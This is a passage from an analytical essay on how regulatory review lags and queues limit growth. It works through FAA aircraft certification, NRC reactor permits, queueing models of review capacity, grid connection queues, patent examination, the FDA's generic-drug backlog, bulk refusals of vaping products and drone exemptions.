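The five-year lag in these examples is at the short end for aircraft. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, certifying a new type can take five to nine years, and amending a type certificate to cover a modified version of an existing aircraft typically takes three to five. The 737 MAX was certified under an amended type certificate, and the process still took just over five years, from January 2012 to March 2017.

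Electric air taxis have taken longer to certify than most airliners, although they are much smaller. Joby Aviation's chief executive told Congress that the company applied for a type certificate in 2018 (Bevirt 2023, *FAA Reauthorization*). By 2020 it had agreed with the FAA on the requirements its aircraft had to meet, and in February 2024 it finished the third of five certification stages, according to *Joby Completes Third Stage of FAA Certification Process* (2024). In November 2026 it still had no certificate and no announced date for one.

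That is eight years since filing, but agency review accounts for only part of that time. Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, reports that Joby expects to do more of its own flight testing in the first half of 2027, before FAA pilots begin their evaluation flights. Its rival Archer had not yet completed a piloted transition from vertical to wing-borne flight, the central manoeuvre for this kind of aircraft, and more FAA staff would not have changed that. But the FAA also had to decide how to regulate a new kind of aircraft, and Bevirt warned in 2023 that operating rules might not be ready when the first aircraft was.

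Recent reactor reviews have been shorter:

| Reactor project | Filed | NRC permission | Months from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, 50-megawatt module (design certification) | accepted March 2017 | January 2023 | 70 from acceptance |
| Kairos Hermes (construction permit) | September 2021 | December 2023 | 26 |
| NuScale, 77-megawatt module (design approval) | January 2023 | May 2025 | 28 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 (construction permits) | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 |
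| TerraPower Kemmerer (construction permit) | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 |
| Dow Long Mott (construction permit) | March 2025 | November 2026 | 19 |
| TVA Clinch River (construction permit) | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 |

These permissions are not all comparable. A construction permit can rest on a preliminary design, and the company needs an operating licence before it can run the reactor. An approved standard design, such as NuScale's 77-megawatt module, has had a fuller review, but anyone who wants to use it must still apply for permission to build a plant (NRC, 2025).

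The second review of a similar design was much faster for both Kairos and NuScale. NRC staff finished the Hermes 2 safety review nearly four months early and used about 60 percent fewer resources than for the first reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If that is typical, the approval lag shrinks from one generation to the next as long as the design changes are modest. But the NRC was also speeding up its reviews in general then, so familiarity with the designs may explain only part of the improvement.

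### The 18-month limit for US reactors

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines of at most 18 months for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors, and at most 12 months for applications to keep existing reactors running. Both periods start with the first required step in the regulatory process. With an 18-month lag, the minimum doubling time is 18 months at R = 2 and between five and six months at R = 10.

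In practice, the NRC applies a looser limit. It changed its target schedules to 18 months on the day of the order, but it counts from when it accepts an application as complete to when its staff issue their final safety evaluation. It has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a future rule. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). That period ended in November 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman had said in May that some rules might take longer.

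The two ways of counting differ by several months. TerraPower, a US reactor developer, filed its application for the Kemmerer plant in Wyoming in March 2024, and the NRC accepted it that May. The staff issued their safety evaluation on 1 December 2025, about eight months ahead of a 27-month schedule, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*. That was about 18 and a half months after acceptance. The permit decision came in March 2026, two years after filing.

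Later projects have come closer to 18 months in total. The NRC counts 14 months for Clinch River, four fewer than scheduled, though TVA received its permit 16 months after filing. TVA already held a permit confirming that the site was suitable, so part of the work had been done in advance. Long Mott is a plant that the chemical company Dow is developing in Texas with the reactor firm X-energy. The NRC's chairman said the agency had "delivered on the 18-month schedule" for that project, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

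Public hearings could still add time after the technical review. Until recently, hearings on contested applications often took years and began only after the NRC's staff had finished that review. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, they start as soon as the agency accepts a disputed issue, and the agency aims to finish most within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This should shorten the delay by letting the two steps overlap, though the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

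### Company time and agency time

The construction permit accounts for a small part of the time a new reactor takes. TerraPower presented its design in August 2020 and aims to complete the Kemmerer plant in 2030, three years later than the Department of Energy originally planned, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). The NRC had the construction application for two of those ten years and finished its review ahead of the original schedule, so the review can't have caused much of the delay.

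The two permits the NRC issued in the autumn of 2026 have not led to immediate construction either. TVA has announced no construction date for Clinch River and is still negotiating over who will pay. Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott, and says construction could begin later this decade and the reactors could start up early in the next.

Counting only the time after filing understates the regulator's part. TerraPower spent years on preparatory work with the NRC before it applied, and Kairos began talks with the agency in March 2018, three and a half years before filing, as BIC Magazine reports. Some of that work was engineering the companies would have had to do anyway and some was showing the NRC that the design is safe, but the public dates don't separate the two. Both companies also still need an operating licence, although the NRC can review that application during construction.

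The minimum doubling time can be found by replacing τ in the formula with the length of a whole generation. Suppose a generation takes ten years, as at Kemmerer, including two years of review that cannot overlap with anything else. If each generation multiplies output by ten, the minimum doubling time is 3.0 years, and abolishing the review would reduce it to 2.4 years. If AI cut the other eight years of design and construction to one, the review's share of each generation would rise from a fifth to two-thirds. The minimum doubling time would then be about 11 months with the review and less than four months without it.

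## What happens when applications outgrow review capacity?

If review capacity grows as fast as applications, even if it lags them by a few years, waits settle at a constant length and have the same effect as a longer approval delay. If capacity grows more slowly, approvals grow only as fast as capacity, and the queue gets longer every year. The slower growth in approvals limits output directly if every unit or site needs its own approval, but much less if the regulator approves designs that companies can copy.

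### Fixed and slowly growing capacity

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications a year, has the staff to decide 200, and approves everything it decides. Applications then start to grow at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year (g = 0.4). Once they exceed capacity, the backlog grows by λ − μ a year, where λ is the annual rate of applications and μ is the number the regulator can decide in a year. Random bunching of applications causes queues even below capacity, but it hardly matters here because the backlog soon reaches the thousands.

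If capacity stays at 200 designs a year, applications exceed it after 1.7 years. From then on, the regulator approves 200 designs a year, however many applications arrive. By year 10, companies file 5,460 applications a year and the backlog is about 11,500, which would take 57 years to clear at that rate.

Now let capacity grow at a continuous rate c of 5 percent a year. Applications overtake it after ln(2)/(0.4 − 0.05), or about 2 years, and approvals then grow at 5 percent. The backlog, B, is everything filed since the crossing minus everything decided since then. If the regulator takes cases in order, a new applicant waits until it has decided B more cases, and since capacity keeps growing in the meantime,

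wait for a new filing = (1/c) × ln(1 + cB/μ)

| Year | Applications a year | Capacity | Backlog | Wait ahead of a new filing | Wait of the case now reaching a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 223 | 221 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 4 | 495 | 244 | 220 | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 6 | 1,102 | 270 | 1,220 | 4.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 2,453 | 298 | 4,030 | 10.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 5,460 | 330 | 10,900 | 19.5 years | 4.0 years |

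*Many-server heavy-traffic limit for queues with time-varying parameters* (2014), a mathematical paper on queues whose arrivals and staffing change over time, defines the quantities in the last two columns separately. An agency's published approval times are close to the last column because they describe finished cases. In year 10 they would show a wait of about four years, while a company filing then would face a wait of nearly twenty.

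Hiring more staff once doesn't help for long. If the regulator had started with capacity for 400 applications instead of 200, demand would have exceeded capacity only two years later than it did. The gap between the growth rates matters much more. If applications grow at rate g and capacity at rate c, the wait for a new filing lengthens in the long run by g/c − 1 years every year, which is seven years per year in this example.

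Something similar happened at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which adds severity scores and product details to public reports of software flaws. NIST doesn't approve anything, but it does have a review queue. Submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, a continuous rate of about 26 percent a year. Staff processed nearly 42,000 reports in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind, according to NIST (2026). In April 2026 the agency stopped trying to analyse every report. It now puts the most serious flaws first, and it moved its old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". Real queues are more likely to end with reviewers prioritising some cases and shelving others than with anyone waiting 57 years.

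### Capacity that follows applications after a hiring lag

Suppose instead that the regulator hires in response to demand, but that getting the money, recruiting and training take h years. Its capacity today then equals the application rate h years ago:

μ(t) = λ(t − h)

Let A(t) be the number of applications filed up to time t, and D(t) the number decided. The regulator has cases waiting, so it works at full capacity, and D(t) is the sum of its capacity over all the time up to t. That is the sum of the application rates up to h years before t, so

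D(t) = A(t − h)

The regulator has therefore decided exactly the applications that companies filed at least h years ago. If it takes cases in order, every application waits h years for a reviewer. This derivation doesn't assume exponential growth, so the wait is still h if applications accelerate or arrive in bursts.

A regulator that starts with spare staff has shorter waits at first. With a two-year hiring lag and the same filings as before, new applicants to a regulator with an initial capacity of 200 wait about 1.4 years in year 5 and 1.9 years in year 10, and the wait approaches two years after that. The regulator's head start amounts to 400 cases, less than a month's filings by year 10.

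The backlog in year 10 is about 7,100, roughly two-thirds as large as when capacity grew at 5 percent. But the wait is a tenth as long, because the regulator decides about 2,450 cases a year instead of 330. The wait can therefore be short and stable even when the backlog is very large.

Hiring doesn't even have to match demand in full. If capacity is a fixed fraction m of the application rate h years ago, and applications grow exponentially, the regulator has decided a share m × e^(−gh) of everything ever filed. The case now reaching a reviewer was filed w years ago, when total filings were e^(−gw) of today's total. Setting the two equal gives

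w = h − ln(m)/g

With a two-year lag and 40 percent growth, a regulator that always hires enough staff for only half the filings it sees has a constant wait of 3.7 years. The wait stays constant because capacity grows at rate g, and the fraction of filings the regulator staffs for affects only how long the wait is. This holds only while filings keep growing. If they level off, the wait at the half-staffed agency starts to lengthen without limit, while an agency that staffs for all the filings it sees keeps its two-year wait until it hires extra people to clear the backlog.

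A better hiring rule would shorten the wait. When demand changes over time, *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) recommends staffing for the number of customers in the system rather than their arrival rate. If the regulator also hires enough people to clear the current backlog in two years, and they too arrive after a two-year lag, the wait settles at about 13 months. The regulator could avoid the queue by hiring for 2.2 times current filings, but if growth then stopped, it would have more than twice the staff it needed.

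As long as hiring keeps up in this way, a capacity limit acts as a fixed delay. In the growth loop with a no-delay rate of 0.7, adding a two-year wait for a reviewer to a three-year review makes a five-year delay. This lowers growth from 0.29 to 0.23, but not to the rate at which a budget committee expands the agency.

Hiring human reviewers is unlikely to keep up with applications for decades. At two reviewer-years per case, the regulator whose capacity tracks its applications needs about 4,900 reviewers in year 10 and 270,000 in year 20. At any time, a third of them would have less than a year's experience, which would probably make the average review slower or worse. If applications grew at 40 percent a year for that long, most of the extra capacity would have to come from spending fewer staff hours per case or using reviewers outside the agency. Once those sources stop growing as fast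 as applications, the results in the table above apply again.

### When a cap on approvals is a cap on output

For any product that needs approval,

growth in output = growth in approvals + growth in output per approval

When the regulator approves designs, the last term has no obvious limit. The FAA (2026) approved the Boeing 737 MAX-7, the smallest version of the MAX, in August 2026 after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review". Boeing kept building other versions in the meantime, and by May 2026 it was preparing to increase production from 42 aircraft a month to 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. The long review kept one variant from airlines, but the factory could keep expanding without it.

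When every unit needs its own approval, output can grow no faster than approvals unless the units get bigger. Each airliner, for example, needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. Boeing staff used to issue these on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA took over the task for the 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing could then deliver only as many of these aircraft as FAA inspectors certified. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates on alternating weeks, partly to give inspectors more time to watch assembly work (FAA, 2025). It returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026, after finding that production quality was similar whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

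A direct limit on production clearly held deliveries back in those years, but there is little sign that a shortage of inspectors did. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA (2024) refused to allow any increase in MAX production, and it held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. Each later increase has followed an FAA review, and Boeing's chief executive expects to raise the monthly rate by five aircraft about every six months. Demand wasn't limiting production, since at the end of April 2026 Boeing had orders for more than 6,200 commercial aircraft that it had yet to build. The FAA imposed the cap because it doubted Boeing's quality control, and more reviewers would not have lifted it. But the cap shows that a regulator can limit production even of a product whose design it approved years ago.

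Each new power plant in the United States needs its own approval to connect to the grid, because the utility or regional grid operator must first study how the plant would affect the network. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in *Queued Up*, found that the typical time from connection request to commercial operation rose from 22 months for plants completed in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024. Many places lack transmission lines, and developers also need land, permits, finance and time to build, so a shortage of people to do the studies does not account for all of that time.

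The economy depends on the stock of working plants, and a fixed per-site cap makes that stock grow ever more slowly. If the regulator approves 200 equal-sized plants a year, there are 2,000 after ten years and 4,000 after twenty, so the stock's growth rate falls from 10 percent a year to 5 percent and keeps falling. If approvals grow at rate c, the stock's growth rate settles at c. The rest of the economy can grow faster than c only if it finds a substitute, gets more use out of each plant or builds larger ones. Developers have turned to larger plants. Rand and colleagues report that the average solar project requesting a connection in 2024 was about three times as large as in 2015, a continuous growth rate of nearly 13 percent a year. The average gas or wind project grew by only about a third.

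### How fast the value per approval can rise

A cap on new designs still slows improvement, even if companies can copy the old ones freely. The value of the designs approved in a year is the number of approvals times the average value of each. If approvals grow at rate c and value per approval at rate q, their product grows as e^(ct) × e^(qt), so

growth in new-design value = c + q

If capacity grows 5 percent a year and each year's designs are worth 10 percent more than the last year's, the value of new designs grows 15 percent a year. If capacity is fixed, c is zero and value grows at rate q. That could still be fast, since the company that filed one design a year in the earlier example used only one review a year and its designs improved 26 percent a year.

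One way to raise q is to review only the best candidates. How much this helps depends on how common very good designs are. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows this for new ideas in general. Suppose each idea's value is a random draw from a Pareto distribution, which has a "heavy tail", so extremely valuable ideas are rare but not vanishingly so. If the number of candidates grows at rate g, the value of the best one grows at g/β, where a higher β means fewer extreme values. With a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, the best value rises only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the same growth in candidates adds a fixed amount each year and the growth rate of the best value falls towards zero.

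The same contrast appears if a regulator with a fixed capacity of 200 could pick the best of each year's filings in the worked example:

| | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 5,460 | 298,000 |
| Share the regulator can review | 3.7% | 0.07% |
| Value of the average reviewed design, heavy tail (β = 2) | 5.2 times the average filing | 39 times |
| Value of the average reviewed design, thin tail | 4.3 times the average filing | 8.3 times |

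For the first ten years, the shape of the tail makes little difference. After that, selection keeps adding 20 percent a year to the value per approval under the heavy tail, but less than 5 percent a year under the thin tail by year 20. If capacity grows at 5 percent and β is 2, new-design value grows at 0.05 + 0.35/2, or 22.5 percent a year, compared with 40 percent if the regulator could review everything.

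The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen a great deal. Jones takes this as evidence for thin tails, where growth needs more and more ideas. In the heavy-tailed model, which Jones credits to the economist Samuel Kortum, the same number of valuable ideas every year can keep an economy growing exponentially. If growth worked this way, a fixed number of approvals might do little harm.

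Fort and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), studied 45 years of US firms' patents and found a fairly steady link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its productivity. That gives little reason to expect new ideas to become so much more valuable that a fixed number of them would be enough to sustain growth. However, patents are only a loose stand-in for approved products, and there was no cap on their number.

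Jones also describes how exponential growth could continue despite thin tails. If researchers can combine N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, and when N grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows fast enough to restore exponential growth in the value of the best one. But researchers would have to evaluate all those recipes. In Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones. Regulatory review is only one stage of that work, and companies can do much of the sorting before they file. An aircraft maker whose software produces ten thousand wing designs has no reason to send all of them to the FAA. A cap on approvals does much less damage when simulation or cheap testing can find the best few designs than when only the full review, or years of use, reveals which ones are good.

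A company facing a long queue can also raise the value of each approval by saving up its improvements and filing them as one design. Bundling helps only if the combined application takes fewer reviewer hours than the separate ones would. It may not, because changes that are harmless separately can interact.

### Why a stable wait can hide a cap

Applicants give up long before waits reach twenty years. Suppose a product is worth V if the company can sell it today, loses value at rate r per year, and costs F to apply for. If approval takes w years, applying is worthwhile only if V × e^(−rw) is more than F, so the longest tolerable wait is ln(V/F)/r. If r is 20 percent a year, a company will wait up to 11.5 years for a product worth ten times the cost of applying, but only two years for one worth 1.5 times the cost. As the queue lengthens, the least valuable products drop out first, and the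 wait could stop growing once the remaining filings match capacity.

Approval times would then look stable, just as they do when hiring follows applications after a lag, but the number of approvals would be flat instead of rising. The missing products would not appear in any backlog, so telling the two cases apart requires checking the number of approvals over time.

The economist Ofer Azar argues that slow decisions at academic journals usefully discourage weak submissions. Submission fees are low, and Azar estimates in *The Review Process in Economics* that a publication in a top economics journal is worth about $37,000 in lifetime earnings. The months of delay are therefore the main deterrent to submitting. In his model, authors who get faster answers submit to more journals that will probably reject them, which adds to the work of editors and referees. Adding reviewers could similarly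 attract weak applications that use up part of the new capacity. The effect should be much smaller for medicines, where a company must pay for clinical trials before it files. It would become more important for any product where AI made plausible applications easy to produce.

Long waits also encourage companies to apply before they have a real project, to hold a place in line. Queues for US grid connections grew by 20 to 40 percent a year between 2019 and 2023. Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues, attributes this growth to cheap applications and low barriers. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association. More than 40 percent of projects dropped out even after signing a connection agreement. If three applicants withdraw for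 every one that finishes, and each uses a quarter of the hours of a full review before leaving, reviewers complete 43 percent fewer cases than they would if no one withdrew.

In 2023 federal regulators ordered grid operators to ask developers for larger deposits and evidence that they control the site, and to penalise withdrawals. Several operators went further. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, paused its review of new requests from 2022 until 2026. California's queue halved in three years, from 363 gigawatts to 182, according to S&P Global (2026). The drop is consistent with many of the requests having been placeholders, although high connection costs and a worse market for wind power also drove developers away. A shorter queue does not necessarily move faster, and the median wait for a connection agreement was still well over three years in 2025.

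Regulators under pressure can also process more cases by reviewing each one less carefully. The European Patent Office spent half as many hours on each patent claim in 2001 as in 1992, according to *Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2009). In the United States, Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million patent applications and found that senior examiners, who get fewer hours per case, granted patents at a 29 percent higher rate than junior ones, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Experience may explain part of that gap. *The Patent Spiral* (2016) describes how careless screening attracts more weak applications, which leave even less time for each.

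Caillaud and Duchêne's model shows why such a spiral is hard to reverse. Suppose a patent is worth $100,000 and applying costs $10,000, so a weak application is worth filing if it has more than a 10 percent chance of approval. When only good inventions come in, examiners have time to be careful and miss 5 percent of the bad ones, so weak applications aren't worth filing. When everyone files, rushed examiners miss 20 percent, so weak applications are worth filing. Either situation can sustain itself at the same fee. Raising the fee to $15,000 would not end the overload, because a 20 percent chance of approval would still justify filing. A penalty for rejected applications works better in their model because it falls on the weak ones.

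Azar, in *The Academic Review Process*, suggests higher fees for journals as well, and requiring authors to review papers in proportion to the number they submit. Review capacity would then grow at the same rate as submissions without anyone forecasting them, provided the authors were competent and impartial reviewers.

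## How have regulators coped with past surges in applications?

US agencies have got through most past surges without doing many more full reviews. They refused applications in bulk or replaced individual reviews with a general rule, and sometimes the applicants gave up. The main exception is the FDA's generic-drug programme, which doubled its yearly decisions between 2014 and 2018 after Congress let it charge fees to the industry. Even there, eight years passed between the first budget request for those fees and the first clear rise in decisions.

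| Surge | Filings | Decisions | Largest known backlog | Wait | What shortened the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | About 890 in 2006, 1,473 in fiscal 2014 | 1,754 in fiscal 2014, 3,619 in fiscal 2018 | Over 3,800 applications | Median of 31 months in 2012 | Fees and nearly 1,200 new staff, over about four years |
| Patents | 475,233 in fiscal 2025 | About 65,000 a year fewer than filings, 2020 to 2024 | 837,928 in January 2025 | 22 months to a first reply in early 2026 | More output since 2025, but the backlog is still well above its 2020 level |
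| Vaping products | Over 6.5 million products by one deadline in 2020 | Over 6 million products in a year | Over 6.5 million products | Under a year for most | Bulk refusals and denials |
| Drone exemptions | None before the scheme, then thousands | About 5,500 granted in roughly two years | – | – | A general rule from August 2016 |
| Reactor licences | None for three decades, then 17 from 2007 to 2009 | A few licences, the first in 2012 | Up to 17 applications | 4 to 9.5 years | Applicants withdrew or suspended more than half |

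### Hiring reviewers for generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine whose patents have expired. Its maker usually has to show that the body absorbs the copy at the same rate and to the same extent as the original, but does not have to repeat the original clinical trials. The FDA checks the absorption data, the manufacturing data and the label, and inspects the factories.

The backlog grew because approvals steadily fell short of filings, years before filings jumped. In 2006 companies filed an average of 74 applications a month and the FDA approved 31, according to Lachman Consultants' *May Numbers Are In* (2015). In 2011 they filed 79 a month and it approved 38. The FDA sent many of the rest back for correction, and companies later resubmitted them. By March 2012 the FDA had more than 2,500 applications waiting and a median review time of about 31 months, according to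 the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*. It also had more and more foreign factories to inspect.

The FDA had asked in every budget request since fiscal 2008 for permission to charge generic-drug companies fees, as it already charged makers of new medicines. Congress agreed in July 2012, allowing the agency to collect about $300 million a year. In return, the FDA promised to meet targets for review times.

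The FDA collected user fees faster than it hired reviewers. In fiscal 2013 it collected $298 million but spent only $121 million, including $18 million on staff, according to *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A year later the unspent balance had reached $278 million. The agency beat its hiring target, taking on nearly 1,200 people in three years against a goal of 923. But of the roughly 1,500 it had hired by the end of the fourth year, about 300 had left or moved to another job at the FDA. The agency also replaced a patchwork of databases with one tracking system and put a single manager in charge of each application.

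Decisions did not rise at all for the first three years:

| Fiscal year | Approvals, full and tentative | Complete responses | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 535 | 1,251 | 1,786 |
| 2014 | 500 | 1,254 | 1,754 |
| 2015 | 612 | 1,180 | 1,792 |
| 2016 | 835 | 1,725 | 2,560 |
| 2017 | 937 | 1,603 | 2,540 |
| 2018 | 971 | 2,648 | 3,619 |
| 2019 | 1,171 | 2,310 | 3,481 |

A tentative approval means the drug is ready but a patent or similar protection still blocks its sale. A complete response is a letter, sent after a full review, that lists what the applicant must fix. The counts come from the FDA's yearly reports, from the *Activities Report of the Generic Drug Program (FY 2013)* to the *Activities Report of the Generic Drugs Program (FY 2019) Monthly Performance*. The exception is 2016, for which the counts come from GaBI Online's *FDA reports record number of generics approvals*.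 The FDA widened its definition of an approval in 2019, so the count in the last row is slightly high compared with earlier years.

The hiring lag in this case was therefore about three years from the first fees to the first extra decisions, and eight years from the first budget request. If capacity always lagged filings by eight years, every applicant would wait eight years for a reviewer, mostly because of politics rather than recruitment.

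Filings also varied widely while the new staff were settling in. The FDA expected about 750 applications a year. It received 1,473 in fiscal 2014, including 635 in June, according to its *Activities Report of the Generic Drugs Program (FY 2014)*. The next year it received about 500.

### Did the generic-drug queue really clear?

The programme worked by the FDA's own measures. When the law took effect in October 2012, the agency had a backlog of 2,866 applications and 1,873 requests to change approved drugs, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Report Recaps Progress, Goals in Generic Drug Approvals*. GAO found that the agency had acted on 92 percent of this backlog by the end of 2016. The FDA had approved 58 percent and sent a complete response to 12 percent, and applicants had withdrawn about 20 percent. The average time to a first decision fell from 26 months for applications filed in fiscal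 2013 to 14 months for those filed in fiscal 2015.

That second improvement was smaller than it looks, because the average covered only finished reviews. It left out 929 applications that were still waiting for a first decision, all of them at least 15 months old. These made up about a third of the applications companies had filed since the law took effect. Of the 2014 filings, which included the June rush, 40 percent were still waiting.

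The industry thought approvals were getting slower. David Gaugh of the Generic Pharmaceutical Association said in *Statement by David Gaugh* that the median time to approval had risen from 30 months in 2011 to an estimated 42 months in fiscal 2014, and that companies expected it to reach 48. By then, more than 3,800 applications were waiting at the agency. Gaugh spoke for companies that were paying the fees and wanted results, but his numbers are compatible with the FDA's, because reported approval times rise while an agency works through its oldest cases, and the first decision on a generic drug is rarely an approval.

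GAO found in a later audit that the FDA approved only 12 percent of 2,030 generic applications at the first attempt. Before the law, the figure was below 1 percent, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Most drugs therefore need two or more rounds of review, and the table counts each round as a decision. In 2018 the agency made 3,619 decisions but approved or tentatively approved 971 drugs.

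There is no good direct evidence on whether faster review let worse drugs through, and the 2017 audit examined only money, process and speed. If reviewers had started approving applications with little scrutiny, the share they sent back should have fallen sharply. But these "complete responses" made up 70 percent of decisions in 2013, 73 percent in 2018 and 66 percent in 2019. The rise in first-round approvals could also have come from better applications, since the FDA published nearly 600 new or revised recommendations on how to develop particular products.

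Refusing incomplete applications played a smaller part. According to Lachman Consultants, the FDA turned away 246 applications without review in fiscal 2016, about 29 percent of that year's filings. Two years later the number fell to 127, apparently because companies had learned how to submit complete applications. The table of decisions excludes these refusals.

Full approvals first exceeded new filings in fiscal 2019, according to Citeline's *US FDA Generic Approvals Break 900 Barrier In FY 2019* (2019). Filings have since fallen, which has also helped. Companies filed 600 applications in fiscal 2025, 140 fewer than the year before, according to Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025). The FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report* shows that 1,326 applications were waiting for the agency at the end of calendar 2025.

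Yet the median drug approved in the last quarter of 2025 had taken almost 26 months. Another 1,845 applications were waiting for their applicants to fix a problem or for a patent to expire, so part of the approval time is outside the agency's control.

### A long shortfall at the patent office

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is a useful comparison because its examiners handle hundreds of thousands of applications a year, one at a time, although a company can sell a product without a patent, which gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. In recent years the office has fallen behind without a dramatic surge in applications.

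The USPTO's backlog of unexamined applications rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to its *2025 Agency Financial Report*. The backlog grew by about 65,000 applications a year, equal to 14 percent of yearly filings. Filings grew by only 2 percent in fiscal 2025, to 475,233, according to the office's director in testimony to Congress (Squires 2026).

The USPTO also underestimated how quickly its backlog would grow. IPWatchdog's *Vidal Addresses USPTO's 'Inherited Backlog'* (2024) reports that the office expected the backlog, then 785,387, to reach 820,200 by fiscal 2026 before falling. The backlog passed that figure within about six months. A regulator that hires for forecast demand would need more accurate forecasts, even with filings growing much faster.

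By April 2026 the backlog had fallen to 776,995, and examiners had sent more first replies that fiscal year than the office had received applications, for the first time in nearly a decade, according to USPTO (2026). The target for the end of September was about 688,000, which would have meant cutting another 89,000 in under six months, compared with 61,000 in the previous fifteen months.

The average published wait for a first reply rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 months in February 2026, while the backlog shrank. This figure lags behind both increases and decreases in the backlog. Applications that got their first reply in February 2026 had typically entered the queue in the spring of 2024, when it was still growing. Dividing the April backlog by yearly filings suggests that a new applicant would wait about 20 months, provided that examiners keep up with filings.

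Examiners with fewer hours per case grant a larger share of applications, which suggests that faster examination may also lower quality here. A falling backlog alone doesn't show whether an office did more examination or spent less time on each case.

### Refusing millions of vaping products

The FDA's tobacco centre had the largest surge of all. A court set a deadline of 9 September 2020 for makers of e-cigarettes and other newly regulated tobacco products to apply, and they submitted applications for more than 6.5 million products, many of them already on sale. A year later the agency had acted on over 90 percent, according to Woodcock and Zeller (2021), in *FDA Makes Significant Progress in Science-Based Public Health Application Review*.

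About 4.5 million of those products belonged to one company. Convenience Store News reports that the FDA refused to file the company's applications because required contents were missing. The agency rejected another 946,000 or so flavoured products in 132 denial orders, an average of about 7,200 per order. Later that month, the denials covered more than a million products, according to FDA (2021).

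These cannot have been full individual reviews. The tobacco centre's science office had just over 500 scientists and programme staff, according to the FDA's *Deemed Product Review* (2021). Split equally, six million products would have meant 12,000 per person in a year, or one every ten minutes of working time. The agency moved this fast by rejecting products in groups for faults that many of them shared.

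Quick refusals are reasonable, because reviewers who spend a week on an application with half its contents missing have a week less for a serious one. Such refusals protect review capacity (μ) but do not increase it. Counting every refused product as a decision would make the tobacco centre look thousands of times more productive than the generic-drug office, although it had only shown that it could recognise inadequate files quickly.

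The remaining products, possibly as many as 650,000, are more informative. The agency said many of these were in the final stages of review. A company with a complete application and real evidence was more likely to be in this group, and the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how long it had to wait.

Bulk refusal works best when bad applications are easy to spot. If AI can fill every required section of an application with plausible text, an agency can no longer reject it for missing contents. Reviewers would have to read it, or check the underlying data, to find out that it was weak.

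### Replacing drone exemptions with a rule

Commercial drones raised the opposite problem, because most applications were for fairly similar and simple flights. A 2012 law let the FAA decide whether some drones could fly before it had written general rules for them. From September 2014, the agency exempted operators one by one from its usual certification requirements. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Audit Initiated of FAA's Approval and Oversight Processes*, it had granted over 1,200 exemptions when auditors announced their review. It had granted about 5,500 by the time they finished.

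The FAA struggled to keep pace with the requests, according to auditors quoted in DRONELIFE (2017). Approvals rose quickly, but the agency did not do some of the safety work that should have followed. It never checked that the 5,500 recipients understood the conditions they had agreed to, according to AIN's *IG Faults FAA Oversight of Commercial Drone Exemptions* (2016).

Even a much larger office could not have kept handling exemption requests this way. The FAA had forecast potential sales of 1.9 million drones in 2016 and 4.3 million a year by 2020, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016). Not every buyer would have needed an exemption, but if one in a hundred had, the agency would have received 19,000 requests in 2016 and 43,000 in 2020.

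In August 2016 a general rule took effect for commercial drones under 55 pounds. Operators who stayed within its limits no longer needed an exemption, and the agency could close petitions for flights the rule covered, according to the FAA's *I applied for a Section 333 exemption*. The rule reduced the application rate (λ) without changing review capacity. It covered more than a type certificate does, because it applied even to designs and operators unknown to the agency.

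Operators still needed a waiver from the rule to fly over people or beyond their own line of sight, and requests for these waivers formed a new queue. Two years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had disapproved 73 percent of the waiver requests and had a significant backlog of requests to fly in airspace used by crewed aircraft. Part of the problem was that applicants sent too little information and the agency explained its refusals poorly.

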